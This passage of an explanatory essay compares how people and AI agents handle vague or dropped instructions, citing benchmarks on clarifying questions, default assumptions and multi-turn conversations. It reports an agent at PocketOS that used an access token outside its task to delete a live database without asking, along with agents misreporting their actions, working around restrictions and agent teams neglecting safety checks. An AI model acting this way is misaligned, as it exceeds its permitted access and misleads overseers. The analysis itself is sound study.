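The omissions could change what a report was about. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the operation was left out, DR Tulu wrote largely about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The agents' citations were about as accurate for vague questions as for complete ones, so checking the sources would not have warned a user that the report answered a different question.

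"Unaware" describes what the agents wrote, so an agent that detected a gap without mentioning it would count as unaware. Su and Cardie's results suggest that this happens. In other cases there may have been nothing to notice, because a question about a drug in general is reasonable as it stands. Wen and colleagues did not test librarians, but a librarian might also take such a question at face value, though a careful one would probably ask what condition the drug was for.

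The agents also had less reason to ask than an office assistant, because a worker who cannot receive a reply gains little by asking. Wen and colleagues note that DR Tulu did not support multi-turn conversation, so the junior researchers had to submit every revised question as a new one. The fair comparison described earlier would give human researchers the same questions and no way to get a reply, or give both the humans and the agents a delegator who answers.

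### Questions that change the plan

Even a worker who asks freely can ask about the wrong things. Suppose the worker in the accountancy office does not know whether Harlow and Brook are still clients, but Brook's files all date from this month. No sensible reading of "old" covers those files, so the worker will keep Brook's folder whatever the answer. Asking about Brook is therefore useless, though it sounds as diligent as asking about Harlow.

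Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built a benchmark called Ask2Decide around this distinction. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and the organisation's records. A person or simulated user plays the operator, who knows several facts that are missing from both, such as that one driver has to be back by 10:00. The agent learns in advance that its first plan will count, so it should ask before it plans.

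Because these are mathematical problems, a program can calculate how much each hidden fact matters. Tang and colleagues give a plan a loss of 1 if nobody could carry it out. They score a workable plan by how much worse it is than the best one, as a proportion of the best plan's value, and never give it a loss above 1. For a hidden fact h, they then calculate

regret(h) = the minimum, over all plans, of max{loss if h is false, loss if h is true}

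This regret is the most the agent can lose with the safest plan when it doesn't know whether h is true. If the regret is zero, the same plan is best whether or not h is true, so asking about h cannot improve the decision. Unlike the asking rule, the formula depends only on the worse of the two cases, not on their probabilities.

Many of the facts that change the best plan have a "twin", a similar fact about another object that does not change it. In one task, the first vehicle's return at 10:00 changes the best plan, but the second vehicle's return at 10:40 does not. An agent that worked out what its plan depended on would learn many more of the facts that change the plan than of their twins.

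| Model | Questions per task | Decisive facts learned | Twins learned | First plans that could not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

When the models received all the facts at the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were unworkable, so most of the failures came from missing information. The three models that regularly asked questions learned the decisive facts only slightly more often than the twins. That small preference disappeared on the 17 larger tasks with proven best plans, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task, more than on any of the smaller sets, but learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the twins.

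These models are recent, so the weakness is not confined to models from 2024. It is unclear whether people share it, because no people took the agent's role. Working out which of thirty drivers' hours will affect a route is hard without a computer, and a person new to the depot might do no better than GPT-6.1 Sol. An experienced dispatcher might do much better by remembering which drivers usually have to leave early.

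The rules also blocked a question that many people would start with. The operator answered only questions about particular objects, so the agent learned nothing by asking "any other constraints?" Tang and colleagues chose this rule because otherwise one question could reveal everything, which is also why the question would be useful in an ordinary office.

In 79 sessions, 19 people acted as operators, answering an agent's questions and accepting or rejecting its plans. When a plan was wrong, 43% of their replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary simulated user omitted it only 7% of the time, so tests that use one may make delegators look more forthcoming than they are. For the results in the table, Tang and colleagues used a simulated user they had adjusted to behave more like the participants.

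### Why workers keep quiet

People may notice that something is missing and still not ask. Research on new employees has long treated asking as socially risky. *Information Seeking During Organizational Entry* (Miller and Jablin, 1991) set out a model of the tactics newcomers use to get information and what influences those tactics. A later experiment, *An experimental study of newcomers’ information seeking behaviors during organizational entry*, distinguished five tactics: asking openly, asking indirectly, going to a third party, observing, and testing, which means trying something to see how others react. Newcomers chose a tactic based partly on how much seeking the information could harm them socially.

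New employees do ask for some kinds of information. Morrison (1993), in *Newcomer Information-Seeking*, surveyed 205 new accountants one, three and six months into their jobs. They got technical information mainly by asking, and most other kinds mainly by watching. They usually went to supervisors for technical information and to colleagues of their own rank for information about norms. This pattern was stable over the six months.

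So the assistant in the accountancy office might readily ask the manager how long the law requires a firm to keep tax records. The assistant would be more likely to watch others or ask a colleague to learn whether this manager counts a silent client as a former one, since that is closer to an office custom. But a new assistant has little to watch in the first week, and the deadline is Friday. Morrison's survey relied on the accountants' own reports and covered information they knew they wanted, so it can't show how many gaps they failed to notice.

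An AI agent may instead fail to ask because of how it was trained. Su and Cardie blame post-training, in which models learn to produce the responses that human raters find helpful. If raters prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question, a model will learn to answer. Jo and colleagues make a similar argument about training models to give a good answer in one go. Neither team tested its explanation by training otherwise identical models with different rewards.

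Post-training may not be the only cause. Shaikh and colleagues cite research in which models without instruction training already tended to follow instructions, probably because the text they learned from contains so many examples of people doing so. That would fit the pattern explanation, since in such text an answer usually comes straight after the request. But Anthropic reports that it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so developers can change the habit. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) offers similar evidence. It tested 25 models on six behaviours that support users' control over their own decisions, including asking clarifying questions. Scores varied substantially between developers and did not consistently rise with the models' abilities.

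Raters who prefer direct answers may be reasonable. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that an experienced user may know that a request is ambiguous and still want the best single reply, because correcting it is quicker than answering questions first. In a chat, a wrong guess usually wastes only a few seconds, so a direct answer is often right under the asking rule too. But answering without asking becomes a problem if a model learns the habit from chats and then applies it to deleting files, where a wrong guess may waste ten hours. None of these studies tests whether the habit carries over, but if it does, that would explain why a model that can recognise an ambiguity goes ahead when the stakes are high.

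The reasons people and AI agents stay silent call for partly different changes. A manager can make it easier for the assistant to ask by welcoming questions or by pointing out a colleague who knows the clients. Those steps don't change an agent's training, but its developer can reward useful questions, and the firm can choose software that lets the agent pause for a reply. Wen and colleagues add that research agents should learn to distinguish gaps that more searching could fill from gaps that only the user can fill. The assistant needs the same skill, because the questions most likely to annoy the manager are those the office handbook answers.

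Adding "If you aren't sure about a client, ask me" might help both workers, since it gives the assistant permission to ask and instructs the agent to do so. But it doesn't help a worker who feels sure. The assistant who follows a previous employer's two-year rule has no doubt about Harlow, and the agent that sorts folders by date may never consider whether Harlow is still a client. The approval list described earlier would work better for them, because a worker can list planned deletions without noticing that anything was missing.

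## Second dispute: what does the worker assume when it does not ask?

A worker who goes ahead without asking still has to decide what "clear out" means. The sensible way to decide is Bayes' rule, which came up earlier as an explanation of models' mistakes with ciphers. For requests it is

P(intent | request) ∝ P(request | intent) × P(intent)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is how likely someone with a given intent is to use those words, and the second is how common that intent is.

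Suppose, using invented numbers, that people who want files deleted write "clear out" 60% of the time and "delete" otherwise. People who want files archived write "clear out" only 30% of the time, because they more often write "archive". The assistant has learned that nine in ten clear-outs in this office end with the files archived. The model was trained only on general text, in which seven in ten clear-outs end with the files deleted.

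| Worker | Archive | Delete | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant who knows the office | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | Archive (82% likely) |
| Model that knows general text | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | Delete (82% likely) |

Dividing each product by the total for its row gives the percentages. Both workers apply the same rule correctly and are equally confident, but they reach opposite answers. An assistant from a firm that deletes everything would agree with the model. If the model found a log showing that nine of the last ten clear-outs ended in the archive, it should switch to the assistant's answer. If it still favoured deletion after reading the log, its general knowledge would be outweighing the local facts, as the pattern explanation predicts.

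Acting on the most likely meaning is also not always right. Given the losses assumed earlier for a single folder, a worker who cannot ask should delete only when it is about 97% sure. A model that deletes when it is only 82% sure therefore has the wrong default for this office and ignores the harm a wrong deletion would do. Knowledge of the office would correct the default, but the model could still ignore the harm of a wrong guess the next time a request is unclear.

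### People and models with the same gap

Few studies have given people and models the same ambiguous task. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) asked both to label sentences X or Y according to a feature they had to work out. "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location, so an X beside it could stand for either. Participants labelled up to 20 sentences and saw the right answer after each, so the relevant feature gradually became clear. The researchers recruited a new person for each series of sentences so that nobody benefited from practice the models did not have.

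OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the best model on this test, did significantly better than the people. Both did worse than an ideal reasoner, which guesses until the examples settle the question and then makes no mistakes. The people may have become tired or distracted, and the models are now very old, but the result does not support the idea that people are naturally better at working out an unstated intent.

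In a second experiment, people had a default that models lacked. Participants saw two labelled examples and an instruction with the key category blanked out. The examples fitted two features equally well, so a worker with no preference would be right half the time, and people generally were. But when the intended feature was negation, as in "Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio", every person got it right. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the word "not" stands out to people in a way it does not to models. A delegator who means negation can leave it unsaid with a human worker, but the same default would not help a delegator who meant the name.

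Training can change how a model fills gaps. The researchers trained an older OpenAI model on 272 ambiguous examples, and it then matched text-davinci-002 on features that were not in the training. The same amount of training on unambiguous examples did not improve it. So a developer can make a model better at inferring intent in general, but no such training would teach it what this accountancy firm does with old files.

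### Defaults that move

A delegator can safely leave a requirement unstated if the worker reliably meets it anyway. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models do this. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They then tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B on prompts that stated only some of the requirements.

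In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Yang and colleagues think developers build common format preferences into models during post-training. "Keep anything belonging to a client who might come back" is a conditional requirement, so on these figures the manager should not expect a model to meet it without being told.

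Developers do not seem to know which requirements their prompts need to state. Without being told to, models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from real prompts. Stating every requirement is not a good answer, because models followed each one less well as the list grew, with a drop of up to 19%.

A model's assumptions also varied with the rest of the prompt and with the model version. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write easy-to-skim text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Across several model updates, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones.

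New employees also bring new default assumptions, and the study had no human workers for comparison. But a manager notices when a new assistant starts and knows to explain things again. A software supplier can switch a model to a different version overnight under the same name, and the manager may find out only when the work changes.

### Which details matter most

The *LHAW* benchmark tests longer jobs. Its researchers, at the company Scale AI, took tasks that agents could at least partly complete and removed one or two pieces of information from the request. They sorted what they removed into the four types described earlier: goal, constraint, input and context. These are the shares of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts, averaged over the four or five models tested on each set, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

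| Missing information | Using online tools | Office work | Repairing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 60% | 91% |
| Goal | 43% | 31% | 61% |
| Constraint | 33% | 43% | 75% |
| Input | 40% | 30% | 84% |
| Context | 83% | not tested | 81% |

The most damaging type of omission varied with the work. Missing constraints did the most harm when agents used online tools, and missing goals did the most when they repaired code. In office work, missing inputs and missing goals did about equal harm. Missing context seems to have mattered least with online tools, but that figure comes from only a dozen requests. The researchers also chose the requests partly by how often agents failed on them, so the size of the drops is a poor guide to ordinary work.

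In a test with Gemini 3 Flash, vague wording did more harm than missing details. Agents completed 29.6% of the office tasks when the researchers deleted a detail and 19.2% when they replaced it with a vague phrase, such as "a specific shade of blue" for an exact colour code. *LHAW* suggests this is because a phrase like "the file" invites a confident guess, whereas a missing detail may be easier to notice. "Old client files" is similarly vague. If the manager had written only "Clear out client files before Friday", a worker might have been more likely to wonder which ones.

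The agents recovered much of what they had lost when they could question a simulated user who knew the missing details. On the tasks with online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 completed all of them with full instructions, 47% with details missing, and 78% when it could ask about those details. This fits the mixed view's prediction that local facts close much of the gap. The remaining 22 points are not all evidence for the pattern explanation, because some agents asked poor questions or none and so never received the facts.

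### What goes without saying

Some requirements are so obvious to the delegator that stating them would seem odd. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) built 205 scenarios around such requirements on a simulated iPhone. In one illustration, a user asks the agent to "delete old documents to free up space". Nobody would mean this to include active projects or files with no backup. In the scenarios, the agent cannot ask questions, but it can find the relevant facts by inspecting the phone. It passes only if it meets every requirement on a hidden list.

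The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios, but Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's main results include no pass rate for people. Human experts checked that the scenarios were reasonable, and others checked a sample of the grading, but reviewing a scenario with the answer in view is much easier than attempting it. In one scenario, two people want to share a pair of AirPods to listen to a podcast. Plenty of people would miss at least one of the three steps the agent has to take: switching on mono audio, centring the balance between left and right, and restarting the podcast after the change pauses it.

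The 48.3% also depends on how the researchers chose the scenarios. They kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the score doesn't measure how often an agent will miss something obvious in ordinary use. The researchers also examined 156 partly successful attempts and found that the agent often acted on what it saw first, without looking for a calendar conflict or an existing setting. The agent could have found the missing facts, so the ceiling on what any worker could achieve does not explain these failures. Shattuck's company commanders made a similar mistake when they did not go back to the statement of intent.

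Models can also assume too much. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave models planning puzzles, part of the user's goal, and the plan the user expected. The models had to name all of the user's goals. Qwen3.5-27B found between 44% and 75% of the goals it had not been given, depending on the type of puzzle, but between 5% and 25% of its answers included goals the user did not have. In the accountancy office, this would be like a worker deciding that the manager must also want the current files renamed.

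### Assumptions inside the request

A request can contain a mistaken assumption. "Delete the Harlow folder" assumes there is only one. Linguists call this a presupposition, and listeners normally accept one unless something contradicts it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested whether agents notice when a search result contradicts a presupposition.

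In one set of tasks, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but there are two reservations in that name. The researchers varied what the search showed. These are the shares of runs in which the agent went ahead and acted:

| What the search showed | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
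| One of two records, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Most of the earlier agents could report the count when asked about it separately, but many of those still acted on the record in front of them. The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, always opened the second record and then held back from acting. More reasoning had a similar effect on one earlier model, gpt-oss-120b, which opened the second record less than 10% of the time at its low reasoning setting and more than 90% of the time at its high setting.

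When nothing pointed to a second record, the newest models acted as readily as the earlier ones. This is the same ceiling as before, and a human clerk looking at the same screen would hit it too, though no clerks took part in the study.

In another set of tasks, the user stated the assumption, for example by asking the agent to delete a folder and adding "It is empty". When the search result showed one item in the folder, agents that normally carried out such requests went ahead 28% of the time, compared with 67% without the added sentence. But in the reservation tasks, adding "There is only one" raised the rate from 65% to 78%, even though the count showed two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier agents checked claims about the record they were about to change but not claims about other records, which they accepted.

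So the manager might do well to add "These clients have all closed their accounts", which an agent can check against each folder before deleting it. The sentence would help a human assistant for the same reason.

The researchers also added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the shop's search tool returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. A tool that required the customer's street before showing any account prevented this whenever the customer gave the right street. Many businesses have human staff ask callers for an address, presumably because people also assume they have found the right customer.

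### Do misreadings repeat?

A second worker is much less likely to catch the first one's misreading of a request if both share the same defaults. Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority result. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that with three versions, a two-out-of-three vote should be enough if the teams make different mistakes.

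Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same case substantially more often than would be expected if their failures were independent, which shows that people working separately from the same instructions can still make mistakes in the same places.

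Language models also repeat each other's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some agreement is expected, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. Since the two studies measured overlap differently, they cannot show whether models or programmers repeat each other's errors more.

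Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, comes closer to a comparison, on a task that depends on reading. Nine models from seven families judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. Kohli calculated how many independent voters the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical errors. The nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 votes. Kohli's figures for people were between 4.0 and 5.8, which suggests that people's readings vary more. But the answer key was the majority vote of 100 people, so a person's "error" meant only disagreeing with the majority.

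To see what this means for the accountancy office, suppose three checkers review the worker's interpretation before any files go, and each misses 10% of misreadings. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that in 40% of cases the three think exactly alike, and otherwise they judge independently. That gives a correlation of 0.4, close to the 0.39 that Kohli found on one set of questions. The probability that all three miss the misreading becomes

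0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0406

| Checkers' errors | Misreadings all three miss, per 1,000 | Misreadings at least two miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 28 |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 41 | 57 |
| Identical | 100 | 100 |

The like-minded checkers let through about 40 times as many misreadings as the independent ones if one objection is enough to stop the work, and twice as many if the office goes by majority vote. They are still better than a single checker, who would let through 100.

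Buying the three checkers from different companies may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one reading method, both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as who made it.

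The overlap between models' errors also depends on the task. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 17 models tested on a set of mathematics problems failed on the same 5.2% of them, but each of 130 science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models tested.

Checkers can also agree on a mistake because they all lack the same fact. Three agents that see only the manager's sentence and the dates on the folders cannot tell that Harlow is still a client, and neither could three human assistants in their first week. Adding a fourth checker with the same information would not help, but one with the current client list could catch the error, even if it ran on the same model as the worker.

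Repeated misreadings also matter beyond one office. A human assistant who misunderstands "clear out" loses one firm a folder, but if a widely used model misunderstands it, every firm that sends a similar sentence may lose folders, and each manager may think it was a freak accident. But the developer may be able to spot the pattern across firms and correct it in one update, whereas nobody can retrain every office assistant in the country.

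## Third dispute: what happens to clear instructions once work is under way?

Suppose the manager had written "keep everything for Harlow" and the worker deleted the folder anyway. A clarifying question or a better default would not have saved the folder, because the manager had already said what mattered. In many complaints about AI agents, the instruction was similarly clear, and something went wrong while the agent was working.

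### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts that people wrote in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They wanted cases in which an agent handled a task in a way the user did not expect, and left out cases in which it simply wasn't able to do the work. With a classifier built on GPT-5.1, they found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories, which they call MANDATE. These are the largest category and the six that bear most directly on instructions:

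| What the agent did, according to the user | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without getting anywhere | 15.4% |
| Broke an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Misreported its own actions | 10.3% |
| Did things outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a serious step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

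Broken instructions and abandoned plans make up about a quarter of the complaints. Complaints that an agent asked too few questions were more than three times as common as complaints that it asked too many. This doesn't show that agents ask too few, because people are less likely to post about minor annoyances, and users in a later survey rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures.

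The shares don't show how often each failure happens either. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 heavy users of agents, showing each person scenarios for five of the categories and asking whether the same thing had happened to them. The ranking of failures by how many people had experienced them had almost no correlation with the ranking from Reddit. For example, 13 of 16 people had experienced excessive flattery or apology, which accounts for only 1.3% of the Reddit failures. Nobody had mentioned it when the researchers first asked them to describe a failure from memory.

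Users also tended to rate more serious failures, such as an agent getting round a security control, as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 across the categories. If the users are right, any collection of complaints will underrepresent the worst failures, because people don't complain about failures they haven't noticed. But part of the correlation may come from unfamiliarity, since people who thought a failure plausible but had never encountered it rated it as more serious and harder to notice than people who had.

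Over the 18 months, the group of failures that includes broken instructions and abandoned plans fell from 31% to 21% of the reports. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions, so users gave them bigger jobs and had more reason to complain about wasted time and money. That may be right, but the share could have fallen even if the number of complaints about broken instructions and abandoned plans hadn't. If users made 31 such complaints in both the first and last months, while other complaints rose from 69 to 117, the share would fall by the same amount.

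The study did not collect complaints about human workers, but it found that other fields already had names for several of these failures. People were evidently making these mistakes before AI agents existed. Project managers talk about scope creep, and aviation researchers talk about plan continuation error, in which a crew sticks to a plan after events have made it unsuitable.

### The same task in one message or several

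A user often explains a task over several messages, each of them clear. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects the result. They split complete task instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one task, the first message asks how much profit a friend made on a house, and later messages give the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value. To check that splitting the instructions had not lost any information, the researchers also put all the pieces into a single message as a list.

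They tested 15 models on six kinds of task and ran each instruction ten times. These are the scores for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on four of the tasks:

| Task | Original instruction | All the pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |

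Laban and colleagues report that the models' performance averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received it one piece at a time. The average proportional loss across models and tasks was 39%. Missing information can't explain the loss, since the models did nearly as well with the list as with the original instruction.

Most of the drop came from inconsistency, as the models could often still do the work but not reliably. For each instruction, the researchers compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile). When the instruction came one piece at a time, scores on the good runs fell by about 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points.

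One reason is that the models answered too early. On the coding and arithmetic tasks, they scored an average of 30.9 when they first gave a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. An early answer has to include guesses about what the user hasn't said yet, and later answers tend to build on those guesses even after the user has contradicted them. On several tasks the answers grew longer with each attempt, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. The answers also reflected the first and last messages more than those in the middle.

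The timing figures alone don't prove that early answers cause the poor results, since a model might answer early in conversations that would have gone badly anyway. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) offers more direct evidence. When the researchers removed a model's earlier replies from the conversation and kept the user's messages, its scores on the arithmetic tasks partly recovered.

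Suppose the accountancy manager writes "Clear out the old client files", then "Keep everything for Harlow", then "Archive them, don't delete them", and finally "Send me the list as a spreadsheet". If the agent drew up a list by date after the first message, that list includes Harlow, and the spreadsheet it prepares after the fourth message may still include Harlow.

The mixed view predicted that agents would lose instructions that drop out of the context window. That cannot explain these results, because every task needed fewer than 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and most needed fewer than 8,000, so the earlier messages were still in the window when the model failed to follow them. Repeating all of them with each new message improved the results by 15% to 20%, but they were still worse than with a single complete instruction, so Laban and colleagues advise users to start again with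 one.

No people attempted these tasks. People also stick to early plans, as Shattuck's company commanders did when they carried on with a mission that no longer served its purpose. But someone working out the profit on a house without any prices would presumably ask for the prices or wait for them. If so, the first difference between people and these models is that the models answer before they have the information they need, and they break instructions as a result.

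The models, which included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, dated from 2025 or earlier, but later studies suggest that the problem persists. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models worked on 542 programming tasks over eight turns, each with a new request. Depending on the model, something that had worked stopped working in 40% to 73% of the tasks, and later turns rarely restored it. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, though follow-up questions may simply be harder.

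However, the drop does not seem to be inherent to language models. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that could search for documents. Most of them also did worse over several turns, but at least one did nearly as well as it had in a single turn.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and customer records. The deletion of its database came up earlier as a case that is hard to classify. Much of the missing detail comes from founder Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

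In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment when it found mismatched login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Railway's system did not require confirmation. In nine seconds, the agent deleted the live database and the backups Railway kept in the same volume.

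The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of these customers. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway later recovered the data from separate backups within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

Crane says that the agent was working under explicit safety rules. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent quoted two of them, one against guessing and one against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a database volume is not a git command, so the agent arguably kept to the letter of the second rule, though it plainly violated the rule's purpose. A manager would expect an engineer who was forbidden to erase code history to realise that erasing the customers'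 data was forbidden too.

The rule against guessing was clear, but it works only if workers realise they are guessing. By its own account, the agent had assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging copy. If it never considered another possibility, it may have seen no reason to apply the rule. The assistant who follows a former employer's two-year rule has the same problem.

An agent's account of its own mistake is weak evidence. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that agents can be sycophantic, so this one might have apologised whatever had gone wrong. Its actions are stronger evidence. It looked for a token outside its task and used it without asking, which fits the MANDATE categories of doing things outside the task and taking a serious step without asking.

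Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or took actions it should not have. It reports that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, argues that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. Abdelwahab gives no evidence for the claim about people, and research in hospitals suggests that people often keep going too, at least when they run into an obstacle.

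### Nurses who fix it themselves

According to Psych Safety's summary of the same title, Tucker and Edmondson's *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003) draws on 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, eight of which had a reputation for excellent nursing. Of the 194 failures recorded, 86% were problems that got in the nurse's way, such as missing supplies, broken equipment or incorrect information, rather than errors.

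The nurses usually worked around the problem. If supplies were missing, a nurse would get them from somewhere else and go back to the patient. PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, which reviews this line of research, reports that about 93% of nurses took the quick fix and about 7% told someone about the problem. Someone changed the system to make the problem less likely to recur in only one case. Nurses had little time, their colleagues admired self-sufficiency, and those who reported every small failure risked being seen as complainers. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette in 2002 that nurses put everything they had into getting each patient what they needed. The most experienced nurses were especially good at workarounds and felt satisfied when they solved a problem quickly.

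The PocketOS agent behaved in much the same way. It met an obstacle, found what it needed somewhere else and carried on without telling anyone. A manager who assumes that a person would have stopped to report the mismatch may be wrong.

The comparison has limits, because most of the nurses' workarounds were probably good for the patient and broke no clear rule. Hospital staff do sometimes break clear safety rules, and a whole unit can come to treat the shortcut as normal. But a nurse who borrows a pump from the next ward can see whether a patient is attached to it. The agent could not directly see whether the volume it deleted was in use, and it did not check. An engineer using the same interface might not have seen this either, but would have been more likely to know that the company's live data was stored nearby.

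Interruptions can also cause people to miss a clear instruction. Tucker and Spear, in *Operational Failures and Interruptions*, describe how nurses have to switch between problems as their patients' conditions change, which gives them many chances to skip a step when they return to a half-finished job. The closest equivalent in a language model is neglecting messages in the middle of a conversation. But the model still has the neglected instruction in its context window, so repeating it only adds a second copy, whereas a checklist reminds a nurse of a step they had forgotten.

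### Somebody else's job

Clear instructions can also fail because several workers share them. People are less likely to step in during an emergency when they know that others could. A 1968 study by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané made "diffusion of responsibility" a standard term for this effect. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in teams of AI agents.

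In one experiment, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had two clear goals. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the average cost should not exceed $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 simulated patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even without a single false alarm, the average cost would then be

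(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how much of one to sacrifice for the other. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine using the same model, with a project manager dividing the job among eight coders. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. It was about 35 points lower with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but the difference was 5 points or less with two less capable models.

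The coders tended to stay within their own parts of the program. Teams tested the finished program on patient records less often than single agents did, and were less likely to fix it when they saw it was missing sick patients. When the researchers accounted for whether a run included testing, discovering the harm and trying to fix it, 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents disappeared.

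That is a statistical association, and the researchers used another Claude model, which knew how each run had ended, to identify these behaviours in the transcripts. But there is also experimental support. When the project manager put one coder in charge of safety for the whole program, the teams tested and fixed the program more as a single agent would, and with most of the models they caught more cases. In a second experiment, where agents recommended news articles, teams again did worse than single agents on safety, but diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly. All the agents were Claude models.

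The coders made the opposite mistake to the PocketOS agent. An instruction to stay within the assigned task would have protected the database, but the coders were already staying within their task, and this harmed the simulated patients. Srinivasan and colleagues note that keeping to the assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that takes the initiative can also do harm. Human organisations face the same difficulty when they write job descriptions.

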